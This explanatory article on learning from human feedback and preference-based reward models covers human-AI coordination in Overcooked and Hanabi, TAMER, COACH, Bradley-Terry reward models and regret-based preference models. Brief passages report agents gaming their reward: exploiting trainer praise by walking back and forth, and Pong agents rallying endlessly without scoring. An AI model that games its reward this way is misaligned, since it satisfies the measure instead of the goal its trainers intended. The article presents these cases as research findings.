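# Learning from human feedback and preferences, and its use in human-agent coordination

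## Rewards, policies and partners: the background

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods that use people's judgements, or records of what people did, in place of an objective that no one has been able to specify. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Its best-known use is in training chatbots. The same human data can also help an AI agent cooperate well with people it has not encountered before. Researchers have studied this use mostly in two cooperative games, Overcooked and Hanabi.

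### An agent in a kitchen

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 timesteps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and a test game lasts 400 timesteps. At every timestep, each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing.

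A program can control one of the cooks, and researchers call such a program an agent. Its observation is the information that reaches it at each timestep, here the positions of the cooks, pots, onions and dishes. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed. The usual notation is $\pi(a \mid \tau)$, the probability of taking action $a$ after a history $\tau$ of the agent's own observations and actions. The reward $r_t$ is the number of points that arrive at timestep $t$. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

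$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later points count for less. With two cooks the total depends on both policies, so the honest notation is $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. An excellent policy for one partner can be a terrible one for another.

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks mostly have to avoid bumping into each other. In Coordination Ring, both cooks must travel around a loop. In Counter Circuit, the fast method is to pass onions over a central counter, though few players notice this right away. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish a soup alone.

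### Hanabi

Both cooks in Overcooked see the whole kitchen, whereas Hanabi is a card game for two to five players in which each player sees everyone's cards but their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI because good play depends on working out why a teammate did something.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens and identifies every card of one colour, or every card of one rank, in a teammate's hand. A discard recovers a token. If a played card is not the next one in its colour's stack, the team loses one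 of its three lives. Under the published rules, losing the third life ends the game with a score of zero.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, far too few to name the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team wants to play. Hints therefore have to convey more than their literal content. If a teammate uses a hint token to point out one red card, the player holding it can reasonably guess that the card is playable now, since there would otherwise be little reason to give the hint. Beginners make this inference in their first game, and experienced players add further agreements to it.

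### What a written reward leaves out

A reward of twenty points per soup is precise and easy to compute, but it penalizes a cook who blocks the doorway or makes the other cook do all the walking only if fewer soups are delivered as a result. It also gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from, since random actions rarely produce a finished soup. Carroll and colleagues addressed this by adding hand-written bonuses for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while soup was cooking and lifting soup with a dish, which they gradually reduced to zero during training. They could remove the bonuses because the game had a true score to train on, which a helpful answer or considerate driving does not have.

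The choice of reward matters even in Hanabi, where the rules define a score. Bard and colleagues compare two hand-coded programs in the two-player game. SmartBot averages 22.99 points and FireFlower 22.56, but FireFlower reaches a perfect 25 in 52.6% of its games, compared with 29.6% for SmartBot. Which program is better therefore depends on whether the goal is a high average or a perfect game. Many people seem to care about the perfect game, as Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once 25 is out of reach. A designer who rewards the average score has chosen between these goals without asking the players. One remedy is to ask them and fit a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour to predict how people would judge it.

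### Two people in a corridor

A better reward would still leave the problem of coordinating with a partner. When two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor, they pass easily if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, but they bump into each other if one keeps left and the other keeps right. A habit like keeping left is a convention. It is one of several equally workable ways of coordinating, and it helps only if the partners share it.

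The standard way to train an agent for such a task is self-play, in which copies of the agent serve as its partners. Suppose passing earns 1 and colliding earns 0, and the agent keeps left with probability $p$. Against its own copy its expected reward is

$$J(p) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

and the slope of this curve is $4p - 2$. At exactly one half the slope is zero. At $p = 0.51$ it is positive, so training pushes $p$ up, which makes the slope steeper, and the agent ends up keeping left every time. From 0.49 it slides the other way and ends up always keeping right. The random numbers that set the agent's starting state (the "seed") decide which. Either way the agent finishes with a perfect score in training. Then it meets a person with the opposite habit and collides every time, although before any training it would have got past that person on half of its attempts.

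Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, but those games protect an agent in two ways that cooperative games do not. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent's unexpected move can only help an agent that has prepared for the worst. Bard and colleagues add that the equilibria of such contests are interchangeable, so a player can pick any of them without knowing which one the opponent picked.

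The corridor problem arises in both test games. In Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues informally observed that self-play agents could usually handle only clockwise or only anticlockwise traffic on a given stretch, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In Hanabi, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found one self-play agent that hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and another, trained by the same method, that responded to the same hint by playing its second card.

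### Measuring coordination with strangers

Cross-play tests an agent with partners it was not trained with. The usual procedure trains the same method several times from different seeds, then swaps the partners. If $A$ and $B$ are two such training runs, and the superscripts mark who plays first and who second, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the score as

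$$\mathrm{XP}(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)\big]$$

A method's cross-play score is the average score over all pairs of different runs. The gap between the self-play and cross-play scores measures how much the agents rely on habits their partners do not share. In the corridor, self-play scores 1 and cross-play averages about one half. Hu and colleagues measured a much wider gap in two-player Hanabi, where agents from a leading self-play method scored 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. Such agents also tend to do badly with people.

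Researchers would ideally have several teams each write their own version of a method, but pairing agents trained from different random seeds is an easier substitute. Wolski and colleagues tested this substitute on one method in the cooperative card game Yokai, varying the details on which separate teams would plausibly differ. Pairs from the same version averaged 4.89 and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85, which is no real difference. This is limited evidence, from one game and one method, but it supports the substitute. A high cross-play score is still only a minimum requirement, since agents can agree among themselves on something no person does.

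A low score is also hard to interpret. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suspected that many Overcooked failures had little to do with conventions. They thought an agent failed when its partner's slightly different timing led to a kitchen state it had never seen. They retrained self-play agents from starting positions taken from games between mismatched partners, but never trained two different agents together.

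| Kitchen | Self-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, ordinary training | Self-play, wider starts | Cross-play, wider starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations explain most of the trouble and that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. The explanation seems plainly right for Forced Coordination but is less clear for Coordination Ring, where cooks have to agree on a direction. Wider training doubled the cross-play score there, but it remains 71 points below the self-play score, which the training also raised. Probably both unfamiliar situations and failure to agree on a direction contribute. This matters for any result in the original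 Overcooked, because a method may look better at working with people when it has only become better at handling unfamiliar situations.

Zero-shot coordination, one of two research programmes that study first meetings, means cooperating with an independently trained partner without any joint practice. Hu and colleagues ask which learning method designers who cannot talk to one another should all adopt so that their agents work together. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they match. If the levers are indistinguishable, they match one time in ten. If matching on one particular lever earns only 0.9 points, two strangers who both reason about the problem should choose that lever, because it is the only one they can both single out. Self-play instead settles on one of the 1-point levers and fails with a stranger. In this strict version of zero-shot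 coordination, the partner is trained with the same learning method, and the agent's policy stays fixed once training ends.

Ad hoc teamwork is an older and looser problem than zero-shot coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces it to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and a formal definition by Stone and colleagues in 2010. According to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), the problem assumes that the agent has not coordinated with its teammates beforehand and does not control them, and that the teammates are trying to cooperate. The teammates can be of any kind, and the agent may learn about them as it goes. Working with a human partner is, strictly speaking, ad hoc teamwork, since no designer chose the person's learning method, though many papers also call it "zero-shot".

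People also share a background, which the abstract lever game removes on purpose. Two friends who lose each other in a city can often guess where to meet because this background makes some places stand out. An agent trained only with copies of itself has no access to that background, but human data can supply some of it.

### Three kinds of human data

Play records are logs of what people observed and did in a task, with no judgement attached. They can be plentiful. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player Hanabi games from a website where enthusiasts play. Records of people in corridors would readily show which side they keep to, but not whether anyone was pleased with how it went. The records also don't distinguish blunders from clever moves, and they don't cover situations that people never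 get into, where a clumsy agent tends to end up.

In a preference comparison, a person judges two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. People can compare attempts at tasks they could not do themselves, and they can mark down rudeness or wasted effort that no score records. But a comparison only ranks the two items shown, so it does not identify the action that would have been better than both. Each comparison also takes somebody's time.

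Written conventions are the rules that players set down for one another. The Hanabi players behind those 147,621 games follow a published set called the H-Group conventions. A page of text can replace thousands of examples, and often includes the reason for a rule. But it cannot cover everything, and Bard and colleagues quote an acknowledgement of this from one guide. Players also depart from the text. Dizdarević and colleagues describe them mixing and adapting the conventions within a single game.

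In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write Hanabi-playing programs, with and without the beginners' level of the H-Group text. Paired with a bot that follows those rules, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 without the text and 20.25 with it, close to the 21.05 the bot gets with its own copy. Paired with bots trained on human game logs, the same model's programs scored 19.34 without the text and 18.17 with it. The text didn't help with these bots, most likely because human players have moved some way beyond the beginners' rules.

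### Copying people, and measuring the distance from them

The simplest use of play records is behavioural cloning: supervised learning that predicts the action a person took from what the person had observed. Given $N$ recorded decisions, training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid \tau_n)$$

where $a_n$ is the action the person took and $\tau_n$ the history before it. The loss is small when the policy gave high probability to what people really did. No reward appears in the formula, so the clone has no notion of doing well. It also struggles off the beaten track. The clones that Carroll and colleagues trained sometimes got stuck, walking into each other again and again, until the team added a rule that forced a random action after three timesteps in one place. And if half the people in the records keep left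 and half keep right, with nothing beforehand to show which, the best clone by this measure picks a side at random. Two such clones collide half the time, even if every pair of people in the records passed safely.

Later training often starts from a clone and tries to improve it without losing what was human about it. That requires a measure of how far one policy has moved from another, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of action probabilities $P$ and $Q$ in the same situation,

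$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The divergence is the average, over actions drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each action is under $P$ than under $Q$. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a person keeps left nine times in ten and right otherwise, while an agent picks a side by coin toss. The order matters: the divergence is about 0.37 (in natural logarithms) with the person as $P$ and the agent as $Q$, and about 0.51 with the roles reversed. If the agent never keeps right, the divergence with the person as $P$ is infinite, because the person sometimes does. Behavioural cloning already minimises this divergence, with people as $P$ and the clone as $Q$, because its loss differs from the divergence only by a constant that reflects how much people's own choices vary.

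## Turning human judgements into a reward model

A behavioural clone learns from what people do. An agent can also be trained on what people think of its behaviour, but its designer has to decide what a judgement measures. Suppose a person watches a cook in Overcooked pick up an onion and presses a button marked "good". The person might be rating that single step, or everything it leads to, including a soup that arrives sooner. They might also mean that the cook has done better than it usually does.

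Reinforcement learning has a quantity for each of these readings. The reward $r(s,a)$ belongs to one action $a$ in one situation, or state, $s$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy $\pi$. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total to expect if the agent follows its policy from the start. The advantage is the difference

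$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

and it is positive when the action beats the agent's average choice. The same button press trains an agent differently under each reading.

### Approval while the agent acts

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, lets a person send positive or negative signals while watching an agent act. The agent fits a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the signal for each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) tested this on Tetris. Their agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, learning about ten times faster than the best agents without a human trainer. In the experiments for *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), trainers practised for about 10 minutes and then trained the agent for about 15.

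TAMER treats the trainer's signal as a reward, but the original version doesn't add it up over time. It sets the discount factor to zero, so only the immediate prediction counts, as *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. This makes sense if the trainer has already looked ahead. When someone approves of a Tetris move because it makes room for the next piece, their signal already accounts for the future, so it works more like an action value than a reward. Adding up such signals can reward the wrong behaviour. If a trainer praises every step towards a goal but forgets to scold the steps back, the agent can earn unlimited praise by walking back and forth. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier researchers had run into such loops with real trainers.

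People also give feedback 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, and a robot that decides every 33 milliseconds makes 6 to 24 more decisions in that time, so TAMER spreads each signal over the recent actions. *Deep TAMER* (2017) uses a deep neural network to predict the signals and, because they are scarce, stores them and learns from each one several times.

TAMER assumes that an action in a given situation deserves the same signal throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones, but the dog's behaviour was scripted. For two rounds it walked straight across the green, took a needlessly long detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the detour. Participants rated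 the first step of that detour differently depending on what the dog had done before. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave it an average of 9.8 if the dog had walked across the green, −18.3 if it had taken the detour all along and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

The advantage reading explains most of this. Suppose crossing the green is worth 10 to the trainer, the detour 14 and the best route 16. The detour then has an advantage of about +4 for a dog that almost always crosses the green, and about −2 for a dog that almost always takes the best route. For a dog that already takes the detour every time, the advantage is zero, yet participants gave that dog the lowest marks of all. They were probably also somewhat impatient, which the advantage doesn't capture.

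MacGlashan and colleagues built the advantage reading into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It has no reward model. The human signal $f_t$ changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Praise makes the action more likely, scolding makes it less likely and silence changes nothing. If the signals equal the advantage on average, this is a standard reinforcement-learning update, and it converges to a policy that no small change would improve.

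On a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one demonstration, the trainer taught TAMER to stay still with a burst of many rewards, then gave it a single reward, and the robot drove off. The single reward was weaker than the burst, so it lowered the signal TAMER predicted for staying still. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. The trainer was one of the co-authors, so the robot trials are weak evidence of how ordinary users would fare.

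COACH depends on trainers giving the right kind of signal. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that it can behave sub-optimally whether the trainer's numbers represent reward, advantage or the policy the trainer wants. They proved that a modified version converges in all three cases. COACH also needs a reaction delay set by hand. The original used 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapts COACH to deep networks, used just over a second.

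COACH's biggest limitation is that it learns only while somebody is watching. An agent may need thousands of hours of play to master an Atari game, and nobody will watch for that long. A reward model trained on a person's judgements can give feedback in their place, provided those judgements are reasonably stable.

### From scores to comparisons

People's scores are not very stable. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined recordings from GUIDE, an earlier system in which 50 people watched agents play three games for five or ten minutes each and rated them continuously between −1 and 1. They found nearly identical stretches of play, at least 100 timesteps apart, to which the same person had given very different scores. They attribute this to people rewarding exploration early on and expecting results later. The evidence consists of plots and selected examples, so it can't show whether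 people's standards changed or their attention lapsed, but either would distort a model fitted to the raw scores.

A comparison avoids much of the problem because the person judges both clips by the same standard, even if that standard changes over time. The person also doesn't have to decide what a score of 7 means. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. The paper bases this on the team's experience of running the project and doesn't report a controlled test.

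The team tested whether comparisons are easier for a machine to learn from than scores, using a program that answered with perfect consistency. On the robot tasks, reward models trained on the program's comparisons worked much better than models trained on its exact scores, probably because the true rewards varied widely in size, which made them hard to predict. So comparisons have some advantage even with a consistent judge. On Atari games, where the team had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better.

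Ji and Chen's method, Pref-GUIDE, derives comparisons from a person's scores instead of asking for them. It slides a window over ten consecutive scores, about five seconds of watching, and assumes that the person's standard holds steady within it. The ten scores make 45 pairs. In each pair the higher score wins, unless the gap is under 5% of the full range, which counts as a tie. The pairs add no information to the scores, but they leave out what was unreliable about them. Pref-GUIDE then fits one reward model per person. In a further version, the 50 people's models vote on each pair, and the share of votes becomes the training label.

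When trained on feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, the individual models beat GUIDE's score-based model in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, they fell slightly behind it in one game, Find Treasure. The voting version did well with either group, and in the two harder games it beat a reward that experts had designed by hand. Converting scores to comparisons therefore dealt with one person's inconsistency over time, but coping with careless raters required the vote.

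### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a reward model has to turn scores into predictions about choices. The usual way dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Give each item $i$ a positive strength $w_i$, and let the chance of preferring $i$ to $j$ be its share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

The odds of people preferring $i$ to $j$ are then $w_i / w_j$, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people prefer A to B by two to one, and B to C by three to one, the model implies that they prefer A to C by six to one. Real people's preferences can violate this assumption.

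Strengths have to be positive, while a neural network can output any number. Writing $w_i = e^{R_i}$ removes the mismatch, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{R_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)}}$$

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. When the items are clips of behaviour, a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards over its timesteps, $R = \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation and $a_t$ the action.

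Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. If the answers are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into the search for a minimum:

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu \log P(1 \succ 2) + (1-\mu)\log P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

The sum runs over all the pairs, and the label $\mu$ is 1 if the person preferred clip 1, 0 if they preferred clip 2, and 0.5 if they called it a tie.

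Suppose the reward model scores two clips at 3 and 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. The loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$ if the person agrees and $-\log 0.269 = 1.313$ if they disagree. Training also changes the scores more when the model gave the person's answer a lower probability. The size of the gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the other answer, so it is 0.269 when the person agrees, which widens the gap, and 0.731 when they disagree, which narrows it.

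A single careless answer can produce a large loss. If two clips scored 12 and 2, choosing the lower-scoring one by mistake would produce a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability that a person prefers a clip scoring 3 to one scoring 2 then becomes $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708$. Because every prediction now stays between 0.05 and 0.95, the loss from a single answer is at most about 3.

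### What comparisons leave undetermined

If the scores are 103 and 102 instead of 3 and 2, the difference is still 1, so the probability is still 0.731 and both losses are unchanged. More generally, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every timestep raises the score of every $k$-step clip by $ck$, which cancels when two clips of equal length are compared. Comparisons can therefore show that one clip is better than another, but not whether either is good.

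Adding a constant to the reward for every step does no harm if all episodes are the same length, as in Overcooked, because every total rises by the same amount. But a Hanabi game can end early, and a constant bonus per turn would reward the team for prolonging it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of a maze where each step has a reward of −1, so the best policy is to head straight for the exit. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, the best policy is never to leave, although the predicted comparisons are exactly the same. They note that the common practice of giving every episode the same length may partly be a response to this problem.

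Comparisons also reveal little about how the reward is spread within a clip. A score of 3 could come from thirty small rewards or from one large one at the end. Comparing overlapping clips narrows the possibilities but still leaves more than one.

People's judgements can be too consistent to show how much better one outcome is than another. Knox and colleagues imagine a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 or losing 10. A perfectly consistent judge always ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. The judge would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, even though the gamble would no longer be worth taking. An inconsistent judge reveals more, because how often they choose one outcome over another shows how far apart the two are in value.

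### The first deep-learning results

Christiano and colleagues, from the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that this loss could train deep networks on tasks far harder than earlier work on human feedback had attempted. Their method runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acts and learns, through reinforcement learning, to increase its total predicted reward. The second picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and asks a person to compare them. The third refits the reward model to all the answers so far, which updates the rewards the agent learns from.

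Running the processes together matters because the agent's behaviour keeps changing, and the reward model has to be accurate for its current behaviour. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, results were poor, and some Pong agents learned to rally endlessly without scoring.

The clips last one to two seconds. People took three to five seconds to answer and could also call a tie or decline to compare. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the team looked for the shortest length that avoided this. On the robot tasks, getting the same result with single frames would have taken many more comparisons.

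The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the answers. The team rescaled and averaged their outputs. To choose questions, the program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent the person those on which the networks disagreed most. This assumes that an answer improves the model more where its predictions are uncertain. On some tasks, however, the method did worse than picking pairs at random. The team called disagreement a crude stand-in for how much an answer would improve the model. Networks may well disagree most about strange or confusing clips, and answers about those may add little information about ordinary behaviour.

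To measure success, the team mostly used tasks with a known score and hid the score from the agent. They also stopped episodes from ending when, for example, a robot fell over, since that would reveal part of the goal. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. Depending on the task, a human answer was anywhere from half as useful as a computer-generated one to equally useful. With 1,400 computer-generated answers, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for steps that usually lead to success. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers clearly worked better than computer-generated ones. The team had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, and this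 hint helped the agent learn.

The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents learned a good deal in most of them. They usually did as well as agents trained on the same number of computer-generated answers, or slightly worse. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 computer-generated answers matched or came close to those trained on the true reward. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on computer-generated answers never matched them. The agent with human feedback failed to finish the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent with human feedback beat one trained on the true score with the same learning algorithm. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so it learned little from the true score, whereas people gave credit for any progress towards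 overtaking.

The results with human feedback come from a single run per task, and in two of the robotics tasks one of the authors gave the answers, so small gaps between human and computer-generated feedback mean little. The broad result is more reliable because it held across many tasks, and the answers came mostly from contractors given only a sentence or two of instructions.

The researchers then tried to teach behaviours that had no score, making the comparisons themselves. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, after about 1,300 comparisons, a car learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

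### Comparisons with reasons

A comparison leaves out why the person chose as they did. Two studies from 2026 ask for the reason as well.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated racing car. The labeller first says whether each of two clips is safe, meaning that the car stays off the grass. If only one clip is safe, it gets a label of 1. If both are safe, the labeller picks the better one, which gets a label of 0.75. The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the label. For a label of 0.75, this happens when the scores differ by $\log 3$, about 1.1, but for a label of 1 the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The learned reward therefore gives safety more weight than speed.

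Giving reasons added little time, with an answer taking 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.1 to 7.4 for a plain comparison. After 500 answers, the car left the road significantly less often than with plain comparisons and slowed down for bends, though its score was somewhat lower. After people had spent 20 minutes on either task, both kinds of comparison also gave better results than quick labels on single moments ("good", "neutral" or "unsafe"). The designers, not the labeller, chose the figures 0.75 and 1, which set how much speed the car gives up. If both clips are unsafe, the label is a tie, so the model never learns that brushing the verge is better than crossing a field. The method withstood errors in 60% of the pairs where both clips were safe, but it failed once more than about 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong.

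In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), the reasons are tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and the reward model predicts both the choice and the tags. The team collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot. They also tried adding a penalty, which needs no extra human input, to keep the learned rewards small and smooth from one step to the next. The robot was trained on the task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three annotators then judged the resulting paths without knowing which policy produced each one.

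| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Annotators' preference, weight 0.1 | Annotators' preference, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to comparisons helped a lot, but the penalty helped at least as much and required no extra work from annotators. Comparisons don't determine how reward is spread within a clip, and the penalty resolves this by favouring a smooth spread. The tags may have worked largely by regularising the model in a similar way. On this evidence it would be sensible to try the penalty before paying people to explain their judgements.

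### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

So far, a clip's score has been the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues think people don't judge clips this way. They imagine two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash but has not yet hit anything. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward, since only the second includes a penalty, for the scrape, yet most people would surely prefer the second. Overcooked has a milder version of the problem. Few two-second clips contain a delivery, so nearly all of them tie on points, though a viewer can often tell which cook is being useful.

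Their alternative is that people judge regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. If $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values under the best policy, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

and the chance of preferring clip 1 is the logistic function of clip 2's regret minus clip 1's. A clip of perfect decisions has zero regret however it turns out. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins, whereas summed reward favours the winner.

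Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. They taught participants the payoffs, including $50 for arriving and −$50 for hitting a sheep, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Because they knew the true rewards, they could calculate what each account predicted. Regret predicted the answers better, with a loss of 0.57 per answer, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for assigning each option a 50% chance.

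The regret model fits better, but neither model fits very well. Those losses correspond to giving the person's actual answer a typical probability of about 0.57 under the regret model and 0.54 under the summed-reward model. Even so, with roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, reward functions learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the summed-reward model. From about 180 comparisons upwards, both models always reached near-optimal driving, with regret usually slightly ahead. The researchers had also collected extra comparisons purely to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

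Regret also has a theoretical advantage over summed reward. Adding a constant to every reward can change which decisions are best, and this changes the regrets, so comparisons made by regret reveal the constant. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons made by regret always identify the right set of best policies, and that comparisons made by summed reward sometimes do not. But regret is harder to compute, because the learner needs the best policy for every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues managed this only by approximation, in a small grid. The account also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is doubtful when the labeller knows less about the task than the agent does.

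If people do judge by regret, many existing reward models may have learned something other than reward. Regret is a sum of advantages with the sign flipped, so the regret model is the Bradley-Terry formula with $A^*$ in place of $\hat{r}$. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a designer fits the standard model to such judgements and treats the result as a reward. With a perfect fit, an agent could take the highest-scoring action at each moment, as TAMER does, without adding up scores over time.

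People's judgements also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose as a given preference model assumes they do. Showing people each clip's summed reward or regret shifted their choices towards the measure shown, even though nobody told them to use it. Designers can't show these numbers without knowing the true reward, but teaching people to work them out had a similar effect. Rewording the question alone helped in some settings. Training in summed reward carried over to a new game with different rewards, but training in regret did not, and the regret group reported more trouble concentrating. These interventions changed people's choices without changing the underlying payoffs, so a set of comparisons partly reflects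 the instructions and the screen layout. This makes it hard to say that either the summed-reward or the regret account is simply true of people.

### How developers collect comparisons now

People spent about five hours giving the roughly 5,000 answers used to train an Atari agent. Christiano and colleagues estimated the labour cost at $36, based on the US minimum wage. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a contract of about $500,000 for feedback data to train chatbot language models as small. A specialist company hires and instructs the annotators and delivers their answers in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. Buyers discard much of the early data while the two sides agree on what they want, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

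Comparisons are still the standard format. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training. Scores for single answers are now used mostly as background information. Chatbot companies also collect choices and thumbs-up clicks from ordinary users, though they don't use all of these in training.

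Developers still update the reward model, but they now do so in rounds instead of continuously. They try to collect comparisons of answers from the model they are training, or from a closely related one, because each family of models answers in its own way. Lambert says the need for such comparisons is not well documented, though published accounts of Llama 2 and early versions of Claude describe several rounds of collection.

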